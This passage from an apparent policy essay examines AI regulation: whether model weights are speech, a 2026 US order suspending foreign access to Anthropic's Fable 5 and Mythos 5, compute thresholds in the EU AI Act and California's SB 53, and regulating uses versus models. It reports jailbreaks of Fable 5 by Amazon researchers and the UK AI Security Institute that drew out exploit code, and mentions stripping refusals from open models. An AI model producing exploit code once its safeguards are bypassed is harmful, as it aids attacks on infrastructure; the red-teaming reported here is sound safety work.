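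Rozenshtein also borrows a point from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who had criticised the reasoning in *Junger*, that everything conveys information about itself. Taking a padlock apart may be the best way to learn how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein makes two exceptions. A ban on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, as a ban on selling a video game would, though most people use hosted models and never need the weights. Publishing weights as a protest might also be protected, although a ban could still stand if the government had an important reason for it unrelated to the message.

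Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view of language models. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) classes weights as data, not instructions. They encode an enormous body of human writing that the developer selected and arranged, so a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would have a different outlook from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court had just said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that curating other people's speech is expressive even when algorithms do it. Paradis does not think it matters that nobody can read weights, because nobody can read the pits on a CD either, and the First Amendment still protects the music.

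If Paradis is right, laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models must meet the hardest test in American free speech law, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly drawn rule. He thinks the government could still regulate AI. Laws have sometimes met that test on national security grounds, and he thinks a ban on systems that give instructions for making illegal drugs would have support in existing law.

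Paradis is persuasive about laws that target a model's opinions. A government that blocked a model for criticising it would be censoring speech, and he points out that China already audits models for their political answers. His argument is weaker when a law depends on whether a model can break into a power grid. A model seems closer to the skeleton key in *Corley* than to a CD, because it can write working attack code that was never in its training data, while a CD only plays back what somebody recorded. A rule based only on size is harder to classify. It depends on neither a model's opinions nor its abilities, so a judge might ask why it covers large models that are harmless.

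Even if weights are not speech, a government could not simply classify AI research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but it also says that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, as would restricting the release of open models or access to hosted ones. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt frontier development, so he had little reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

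Courts have so far avoided the main questions. Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to be asked whether a language model's output is speech said it was "not prepared" to decide, and the case then settled. Disclosure duties, which seem the mildest kind of rule, have also been challenged in court. Musk's xAI sued over a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data, arguing that it compels speech. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law but warned that xAI might still win, and the company appealed.

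### Two attempts to treat models as exports

The Biden administration was the first to try restricting model weights, in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule dealt mostly with chips, but it also required export licences for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so the licensing was never tested. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the administration complained that the rule had "stifled American innovation".

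The second attempt was the order of 12 June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, called it the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up a purely voluntary system for vetting such models.

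Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern.

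The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

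Anthropic's main objection was that other public models could do the same things, and its own tests later gave this some support. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried could produce the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the security executive Katie Moussouris, to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

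Xander Davies, who leads a testing team at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote on 9 June that his team had jailbroken Fable 5 for single questions within a few hours. After two more days the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task, and he reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that nobody knew whether his findings had influenced the order. Anthropic's statement that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak may well have been correct, but Davies' findings suggest that the safeguards were easier to get around than the statement implied.

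Anthropic said that governments should have the power to block a model, under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Yann LeCun objected more broadly. At a trade fair in Paris, he compared the order to a ban on the printing press, which he said had let everyone read the Bible and made people smarter. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." LeCun also expected the order to have little effect, pointing to the many Chinese models with open weights.

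His comparison is apt in one respect, since the order excluded people because of their nationality and not for anything they had done. But the owner of a printing press can use it without asking the inventor, while Anthropic's customers never had the model weights. A ban on publishing weights would be much more like a ban on presses.

The same distinction complicated the government's legal case. Export law covers giving controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States, but a Fable user never receives the weights or the code. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department might have replied that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, a technique called distillation, but the essay doubts that this possibility makes access an export.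 The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers back onto Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026), and it withdrew the order a week after the lawsuit was filed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos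 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests, and it promised officials earlier access to future models.

### Hosted models and open weights

The June order showed that a government can restrict a hosted model within hours, without anyone searching a computer or seizing a file. But Americans lost access along with foreigners. A company could narrow the effect by demanding identity documents from every user, which would reduce everyone's privacy.

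The same letter would have achieved almost nothing against an open-weight model, and supporters of open models accept this. Nvidia's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need capable models of their own and asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". Andreessen Horowitz was among the first to sign, according to ComplexDiscovery.

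Any check on a dangerous open-weight model therefore has to come before release, when American courts are most hostile to restrictions if they regard weights as speech. The government would need real evidence about that specific model and a better procedure than the encryption rules had. The June order was no improvement on those rules, because it came in a confidential letter and set no public standard for what would be safe enough. A statute with published criteria, firm deadlines and a right of appeal would avoid the faults the Ninth Circuit found in 1999, but it would still have to withstand Paradis's argument.

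## Laws triggered by an amount of computation

The "regulating math" objection is closest to true when a law sets a compute threshold, because someone must then count arithmetic operations to determine which developers have duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26 operations.

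### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of the training compute, C:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight per token. Using a weight to compute a guess takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so for them P should be the number used per token.

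For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations, which is just under the European threshold. The developer would still have the basic duties that apply to any general-purpose model, for which the Commission's rough cutoff is 10^23. It would have to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

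Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both the EU and California thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the model's developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. California would require the developer to publish a short report on the model and to report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before, the developer would also have to publish and follow a safety framework.

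The smaller model is close to the European threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so the true figure might be almost 1.2 × 10^25. Besides the main training run, the total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic data (training text that a model wrote), including samples the developer throws away. Slightly more than 10^24 extra operations of this kind would put the smaller model over the threshold. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count.

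A developer can also estimate the computation from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, this comes to about 10^23 operations. A cloud company could make a similar estimate of a customer's computation from its own records, without seeing the model.

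### Togelius and the personal computer

Togelius (2023), in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, argued that any AI safety law that worked would end in surveillance of everyone's computers. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI is a loose collection of methods, and nobody knows which one will produce the next advance.
2. Different methods can reach the same ability, so if a law restricts one method, researchers will switch to another.
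3. The underlying operations are simple and run on any computer, and people could spread a large job over many personal machines.
4. An effective law would therefore have to let some agency monitor what people compute on their laptops and phones, under a definition of AI that keeps changing.
5. That would be intolerable.

He concluded that freedom of speech includes freedom to compute, and that governments should regulate products, such as credit scoring systems, rather than large models. He also thinks the existential threat from AI is imaginary, but he meant the argument to worry people who believe it is real.

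The history of AI supports the step about switching methods. For example, programs can plan by tree search or by evolutionary algorithms, and Togelius notes that older recurrent networks can perform comparably to transformers. But he was criticizing proposals to restrict models above a certain number of parameters, which a developer could avoid by building several small models that communicate. A compute threshold is harder to avoid this way because it is measured in operations, whatever the method, and the Commission adds up the compute of models whose weights a developer merges. A new method escapes the threshold only if it needs much less computation, so the strength of this step depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

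Any computer can perform the operations used in training, but ordinary computers can't practically train a frontier model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip much faster than most laptops, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, it would need about 1,000 years to reach the European threshold and 10,000 years to reach the Californian one. Ten thousand such chips could reach the Californian threshold in a year, so a network of volunteers is conceivable. But the machines in a training run have to keep exchanging updates, and home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre.

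Training a frontier model also costs a lot of money. Dario Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took perhaps 3.6 × 10^25 operations, at a few tens of millions of dollars. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, supporters of SB 53 said that the companies covered by the bill were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure for all purposes, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

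Few organisations can pay for this much computation. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models, from 12 developers, that probably exceeded 10^25 operations. Only two had estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, which is plausible. It also says that no existing model meets the law's threshold, which conflicts with Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok-3. The numbers have grown since then. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens more models would probably cross the European threshold within months.

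Regulators can identify companies like these without inspecting personal computers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for regulating AI through hardware because large-scale computing is detectable and depends on a concentrated supply chain, and it compares compute to uranium. Togelius had rejected the nuclear comparison because he thought nuclear treaties work only when materials such as uranium and enrichment equipment are scarce and expensive, while everybody already has a computer. Frontier AI chips resemble enrichment equipment more than he acknowledged, but he was right that society loses more by restricting AI, which has many ordinary uses, than by restricting nuclear weapons.

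Existing threshold laws do not need the surveillance Togelius feared. But he was asking what it would take to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, and his argument gets stronger as the compute needed for that ability falls. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months. If so, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in roughly two to three years. In seven to thirteen years it will take 10^22, about what a single A100 chip can perform in a year. An extrapolation that long is not very reliable, and faster chips would shorten the wait. Still, a threshold probably provides control for years but not permanently, and Togelius may be describing a real problem of the 2030s.

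People who download a model don't have to wait for training to get cheaper. In October 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The choice Togelius described could therefore come much sooner for a government that wanted to stop people from running a dangerous model.

### Hooker's critique and the idea of a first filter

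Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, wrote the best-known technical critique of compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports her argument that nobody knows exactly how risk depends on compute and that the link keeps shifting, which makes fixed thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Developers can improve a model without much more training, for example by letting it compute longer before answering, and a small model can sometimes match an older, larger one.

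Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. They call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and they agree that some large models are harmless and some small ones may not be. But they think Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which is only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models should then determine which precautions the developer must take. The measure used to pick out models has to be cheap, available before training starts and possible for outsiders to check. Capability tests predict danger better, but they can only be run on a finished model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also treats compute thresholds as a first filter, to be used alongside limits on capability and risk.

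Epoch has estimated training compute from benchmark scores, which gives some idea of how good the proxy is. For models whose true compute it knew, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. That seems good enough for a first filter, since the two thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But Epoch compared only models of similar efficiency, and it did not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of computation when they answer.

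A compute threshold can make a developer pay for unnecessary tests of a harmless large model, while the law may not require anybody to check a small model that is dangerous. The AI Act partly corrects for both errors, since a developer can contest its classification and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities. SB 53 has no such procedure for individual models, so Hooker's critique is a stronger objection to the Californian threshold than to the European one.

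### Updating the number

Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute. In February 2024, Google said its new Gemini 1.5 Pro was comparable in quality to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then its largest model. Epoch roughly estimates that training took 1.6 × 10^25 operations for 1.5 Pro and 5 × 10^25 for 1.0 Ultra. Models with a given ability will therefore gradually fall below a fixed threshold that used to cover them.

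Regulators could update the threshold, but Heim and Koessler point out that it isn't clear whether they should raise or lower it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. If efficiency has doubled every 6 to 12 months since then, a developer could now match it with between 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 operations. If GPT-4's abilities were dangerous, the threshold should be much lower. But after more than three years of public use, hardly anyone thinks they were, which is a reason to raise it. Cheaper computing also brings smaller companies over a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations and 81 would exceed 10^26.

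A threshold set relative to the largest training run, such as a tenth of its computation, would keep the number of covered models steadier. But developers would find it harder to know before training whether the law will apply to them, since that would depend on the size of their competitors' training runs.

The EU has a poor record so far of updating its threshold. *Recital 111* of the Act describes 10^25 as an "initial" threshold, and *Article 51* requires the Commission to change it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies, and that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The following April, the Commission still had not committed to one. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models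 become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's website describes the threshold as "currently under review". The Commission did not need a new law to change the number, so the delay supports critics who say that technical rules become outdated even when lawmakers plan for updates.

California made updating the definitions harder. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review them every year but can only recommend changes. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Removing it made the law more predictable for companies but took away the state's quickest way to correct a mistake.

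### Computation after training, and distillation

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and neither law counts the computation this takes. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computation of this kind could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. It shows a case in which performance had not plateaued after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But it also says that a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase until researchers learned how to use it.

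Counting the computation used to run a model toward the threshold would be awkward, because the total depends on the user. The same model might be over the limit when a laboratory runs it for a week on one problem, and far under it when somebody asks for a recipe. The paper tentatively suggests a second, lower threshold for training compute, which would cover more of the models that users could strengthen by running them for longer. Cost also gives some protection, because a developer pays for training once but someone has to pay for long reasoning every time. This expense would restrain a lone attacker with a small budget much more than it would restrain a government.

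Training after the main run is easier to include in the count. Heim and Koessler advised against counting it, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much computation as the main run, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also cited estimates that changes made after the main run could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The EU and California both count fine-tuning. That now looks like the better choice because developers of reasoning models have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

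Distillation, here meaning training a small model on a large one's answers, is the more obvious gap. The European guidelines count the computation used to generate those answers, if the answers stay private, but not the computation used to train the large model.

Suppose the trillion-parameter model above writes 1 trillion tokens to train a student model. Writing each token takes only the two operations per weight needed to produce a guess, so the whole text takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. If the student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens in total, its own training takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The total is 3.2 × 10^24, less than a third of the European threshold, even though the student learned from a model far above that threshold. Similar cases may already be common. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, small reasoning models from 2025, were probably below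 10^25.

When a model is trained with little compute on a frontier model's outputs, a regulator could add the frontier model's compute to the smaller model's total. But then the smaller model's developer would have the same duties as the frontier model's developer, however little capability the smaller model had gained. Designating particular models, as the AI Act allows, works better when the smaller model is dangerous, provided somebody tests it.

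### Counting money instead

Investors complain instead that compute thresholds cover startups. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that revenue is clearly the better test if lawmakers want to reach companies that can afford to comply. He argued that startups can build frontier models too. A technical colleague had told him that every model costs $100 million to build, so he thought a cost threshold at that level would not separate small companies from large ones. The colleague was exaggerating, given what Amodei said about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the point about startups is reasonable.

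SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million during negotiations. The text, in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further legislation.

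But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for lawyers and testers, not the danger of its models. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. If a company like that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, it would have to publish the short report and disclose critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. A test based on spending would cover it. Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that frontier rules apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development.

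Rules that apply to companies rather than individual models can also address distillation and long reasoning, because they can cover everything a frontier laboratory builds, regardless of training compute. SB 53 does this only in part. It requires large developers to report to the state on risks from models they use internally, but their safety frameworks have to cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reporting incidents with smaller models is voluntary. A distilled model can therefore fall outside most of the law even when its developer is fully subject to it.

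A spending test is also hard to describe as a restriction on mathematics, since governments already use company size to decide who must file audited accounts. It would still not cover a developer who cheaply fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model, or a newcomer that matched frontier models on a small budget. Both cases will become more common as training gets cheaper.

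## Regulating the model or regulating its uses

Compute and spending thresholds determine which developers a law covers, but many critics of SB 1047 thought the law should not have targeted developers. They want rules for harmful uses of AI and none for the general-purpose technology. Their objection is more careful than the "regulating math" slogan because it accepts that governments may regulate AI.

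### The case for regulating uses

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng uses his comparison with an electric motor to argue against liability for developers. If motor makers were liable whenever someone used a motor to do harm, he says, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. That might stop some guided bombs, but society would also lose its blenders and dialysis machines. Regulators who look at applications, he argues, can work out how to make a blender safe and can ban certain munitions outright.

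Jeremy Howard had made a similar case before SB 1047 existed. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Howard pointed out that when someone misuses a general-purpose tool, the law normally punishes that person, not the toolmaker. He still supported the EU's plan to regulate high-risk applications, and he wanted rules requiring companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks and audits beforehand in some cases.

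Andreessen Horowitz supports regulating harmful uses of AI but not its development. In the firm's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Matt Perault complains that people hear this as "do not regulate". He says the firm wants governments to act when somebody uses AI to break consumer protection, civil rights or criminal law. This approach relies mostly on existing laws, so the firm is asking for less than Howard does.

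Li objected that SB 1047 did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, predicted that the bill would lead to a "more dangerous, less safe world", according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*.

Their combined argument has four premises:

1. Whether a model causes harm depends on the context in which somebody uses it.
2. The developer cannot foresee those contexts.
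3. Existing law already covers the harmful acts.
4. Duties on developers will deter open releases and academic work.

### Context and capability

The best-known defence of the premise about context is *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on the blog now called AI as Normal Technology. One of its examples is phishing. An email urging someone to open an attachment before a deadline could be ordinary office mail. The malicious part is the attachment, which isn't shown to the model, so a model could avoid helping phishers only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. The essay allows a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse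 material, which is harmful however it is used.

These examples show that a model often lacks the information needed to identify its user's purpose, but they are weaker evidence against a law about capabilities. Before anyone has chosen a target, testers can investigate whether a model would substantially help an unskilled person break into a power grid. Ng is right that examining a motor won't reveal whether a blender is safe, but it will reveal how powerful the motor is. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

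Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this themselves. They want testers to build the strongest attacks they can with a model, to warn defenders of what criminals will soon be able to do. They expect developers to do this badly, because a developer that found its model useful for hacking and couldn't prevent that use would have to admit to knowingly releasing a hacking tool, so it would rather not find out. They conclude that third parties should lead the testing. A legislature could reasonably make such testing a legal duty, which would be a model-level rule. The essay doesn't go that far, but it does suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

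### What a developer can foresee

Li wrote that no developer can predict every possible use of a model. Paul Lekas, who works for a software trade association, made the same complaint in a Los Angeles Times op-ed paired with an opposing one by Last. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered in *Dear Fei-Fei* that SB 1047 never required such predictions, and that the large companies had already promised at the White House and in Seoul to do much of what it did require. Marcus is right about the text, which covered only a few kinds of mass harm. A developer can foresee that someone might use its model to attack a power grid without knowing who will attack or which grid. Lekas had a better point when he said that no generally accepted technical standards existed for measuring these risks.

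The developer also knows more about the model than anyone else. It chose the training data, it can test the model with the safeguards switched off, and if it hosts the model, it can see what customers ask for. Narayanan and Kapoor note that judging an account after hundreds of queries is much easier than judging each query as it arrives. A prosecutor who enters the case after an attack has none of these advantages.

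But a developer that finds a danger may not be able to remove it. Ng points out that nobody knows how to stop people from fine-tuning the safeguards out of an open model, and that jailbreaks also work on closed ones. Howard concluded in 2024 that if developers had to show that a model was safe before releasing it, they could never release an open one. He is roughly right about open-weight models that have a dangerous capability, but his conclusion is too strong for models whose tests find nothing alarming.

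### Acts that are already illegal

In September 2024 Stoica was the first of 228 people to sign an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. Another signatory, Travis Porco, added a note saying that "existing laws already cover malicious use of products". He compared AI developers to car makers, whom nobody blames when criminals misuse cars.

The bill's supporters agreed that the attacks were illegal but argued that outlawing them was not enough. Transformer's *Wiener* reported that Ari Kagan, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, said at a town hall with Wiener that year that a ban would not stop a terrorist organisation from using a powerful model to cause a catastrophe, and that by the time anyone goes to jail "the train has already left the station". Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, argued in the other Los Angeles Times op-ed that existing law lacked a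 way to prevent the harm and that the bill provided one.

This reply is strong for mass harm but weak for most other harm. Punishment deters people who expect to get caught and have something to lose, which includes most fraudsters and nearly all companies. It does little to deter a terrorist, and a hacker who does $500 million of damage can't pay for it. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that safety rules set in advance work better than lawsuits when culprits can't pay or are likely to escape, but lawsuits work better when the people running a risk understand it much better than the regulator does. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. That favours a law that sets rules in advance but leaves developers to assess their own models, which is roughly what SB 1047 had become by its final version.

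Use-level rules can also act early, a point missing from Kagan's reply. In his 2023 essay, Howard proposed securing places such as chemical laboratories. If benchtop DNA printers turned out to be able to produce a dangerous pathogen, he wrote, hardening all of them would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. The comparison is unfair because threshold laws don't restrict all the world's computers. But the proposal is good, and it would work even against an attacker who used no AI. Howard was too confident that defenders would be ready in time. He reasoned that an AI system able to exploit a weak point could also find it for the defenders. But replacing the equipment can take years even if the weak point is found in minutes, and many owners won't look for weak points.

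Both sides were also imprecise about what existing law says about toolmakers. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, pointed out that anyone harmed by a model, large or small, could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. Howard made an exception for toolmakers who were negligent or directly contributed to the harm, which puts him fairly close to the bill's final standard of reasonable care. The two sides still disagree about whether the state may require tests and precautions before anyone is harmed.

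California could regulate both AI models and their uses. When Representative Lofgren accused Wiener of neglecting present harms, Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, listed nine other AI bills before the legislature that session, on matters such as sexual deepfakes, deceptive election material and automated decisions. He added that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024) agreed that good bills on specific misuse did not remove the need to prevent future harms. This answers Li's complaint about bias and deepfakes, but not her claim that SB 1047 would itself do damage.

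### Open models and universities

Supporters usually answered the claim about open release and academic work by arguing that few companies would be affected. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice wrote in *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation* (CalMatters) that most startups and researchers would notice no difference, and Marcus said that a company able to afford a $100 million training run was hardly "little tech".

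Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, wrote in the veto letter that the open-source community builds on models trained by big organisations, and that the bill would make it too risky for those organisations to release weights. A student who fine-tunes an open model would have no duties under the law, but might not get new models to work with. This is the strongest version of Li's worry about universities, and raising the threshold does not address it. The AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill would also harm security, because outsiders who have the weights can find flaws in both open and closed models.

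Perault says people tell him not to worry about a rule because it covers only three or five companies, but his firm wants many companies at the frontier. Howard has a related fear. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, he wrote that if the creators of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to create them.

How much a law deters open release depends on the duty it imposes. Publishing a safety plan is about as much of a burden for an open developer as for a closed one. Liability for what strangers do with copies of a model is a far heavier burden on an open developer, who can't monitor those strangers or cut them off. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for SB 1047 and weak for a transparency law such as SB 53. The signatories made predictions but didn't estimate how many releases the bill would prevent, and quite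 a few of them ran or funded companies that depended on open models.

### Pathogens, medicines and aircraft

Last and Marcus point out that governments already require safety tests for cars, aircraft and medicines before anyone is harmed. American laboratories must also register with the federal government before keeping certain dangerous microbes, whatever they intend to do with them. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies the designs of aircraft engines separately from the designs of the aircraft that use them, which is a counterexample to Ng's motor analogy.

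These examples refute the idea that the law governs only uses, but it is much less clear that the same methods would work for AI. An engine certifier knows that the engine will power an aircraft, and a company seeking approval for a medicine must say which condition it treats. Regulators then judge the results of established tests against that purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and as Lekas said, the tests were not settled.

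Product rules also deal mostly with ordinary use. An aircraft certificate means that the plane should be safe to fly, not that a hijacker couldn't misuse it. Lekas used the supporters' own medicine analogy against SB 1047 on these grounds, saying the bill was like halting production of a prescription drug because somebody had taken it illegally or overdosed. But regulators do consider misuse when it is serious enough. American drug regulators assess whether a new medicine is likely to be abused, and aviation regulators required stronger cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001. Lekas's comparison is a good argument against banning a useful model because of a rare abuse, but not against requiring safeguards against misuse.

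Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyist Collin McCune prefers a different precedent, nuclear power. He says the United States has built only two or three new plants in the 50 years since it set up its nuclear regulator, and that nobody intended this. The figure is misleading, because dozens of reactors that were already planned or under construction opened after the regulator was set up, and high costs and the Three Mile Island accident also discouraged new ones. The example is still a fair warning about licensing, because a licensing agency gets blamed for accidents but rarely for plants that nobody builds. It has little bearing on a duty to test and report.

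Some people who worry about advanced AI also dislike the product analogy. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many policy proposals fail to confront "the technical and strategic realities of safely creating powerful AI". One weakness of the analogy is that product rules usually assume the public is in danger only once a company starts selling something, but an AI system might do harm while still inside the laboratory that built it.

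The pathogen analogy avoids this problem, since a microbe is dangerous before anyone sells it and, like a file of weights, can spread after it escapes. But few people outside laboratories need anthrax, while more than a billion people use AI. The analogy therefore supports strict control of a model that tests have shown to be exceptionally dangerous, but not of every large model.

### Three hard cases

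Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that can break into power grids but refuses to. Someone removes the refusals, and a gang uses the modified model to attack a grid. A rule on uses lets the state prosecute the gang if it can find them. The monitoring duty that Narayanan and Kapoor suggest would not help, because the gang runs the model on its own machines. Only the developer could have prevented the attack, by testing the model with its refusals removed and then keeping the weights private.

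Model-level rules therefore do better here, provided the capability is real and attackers couldn't get it elsewhere. The second condition is hard to meet. If an equally capable open model is already available from another country, withholding this one mainly deprives defenders. In early 2024, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues made this kind of comparison and judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk in non-consensual intimate imagery. Their judgement about vulnerability detection applied to much weaker models than today's, so a regulator would have to repeat the comparison for each generation.

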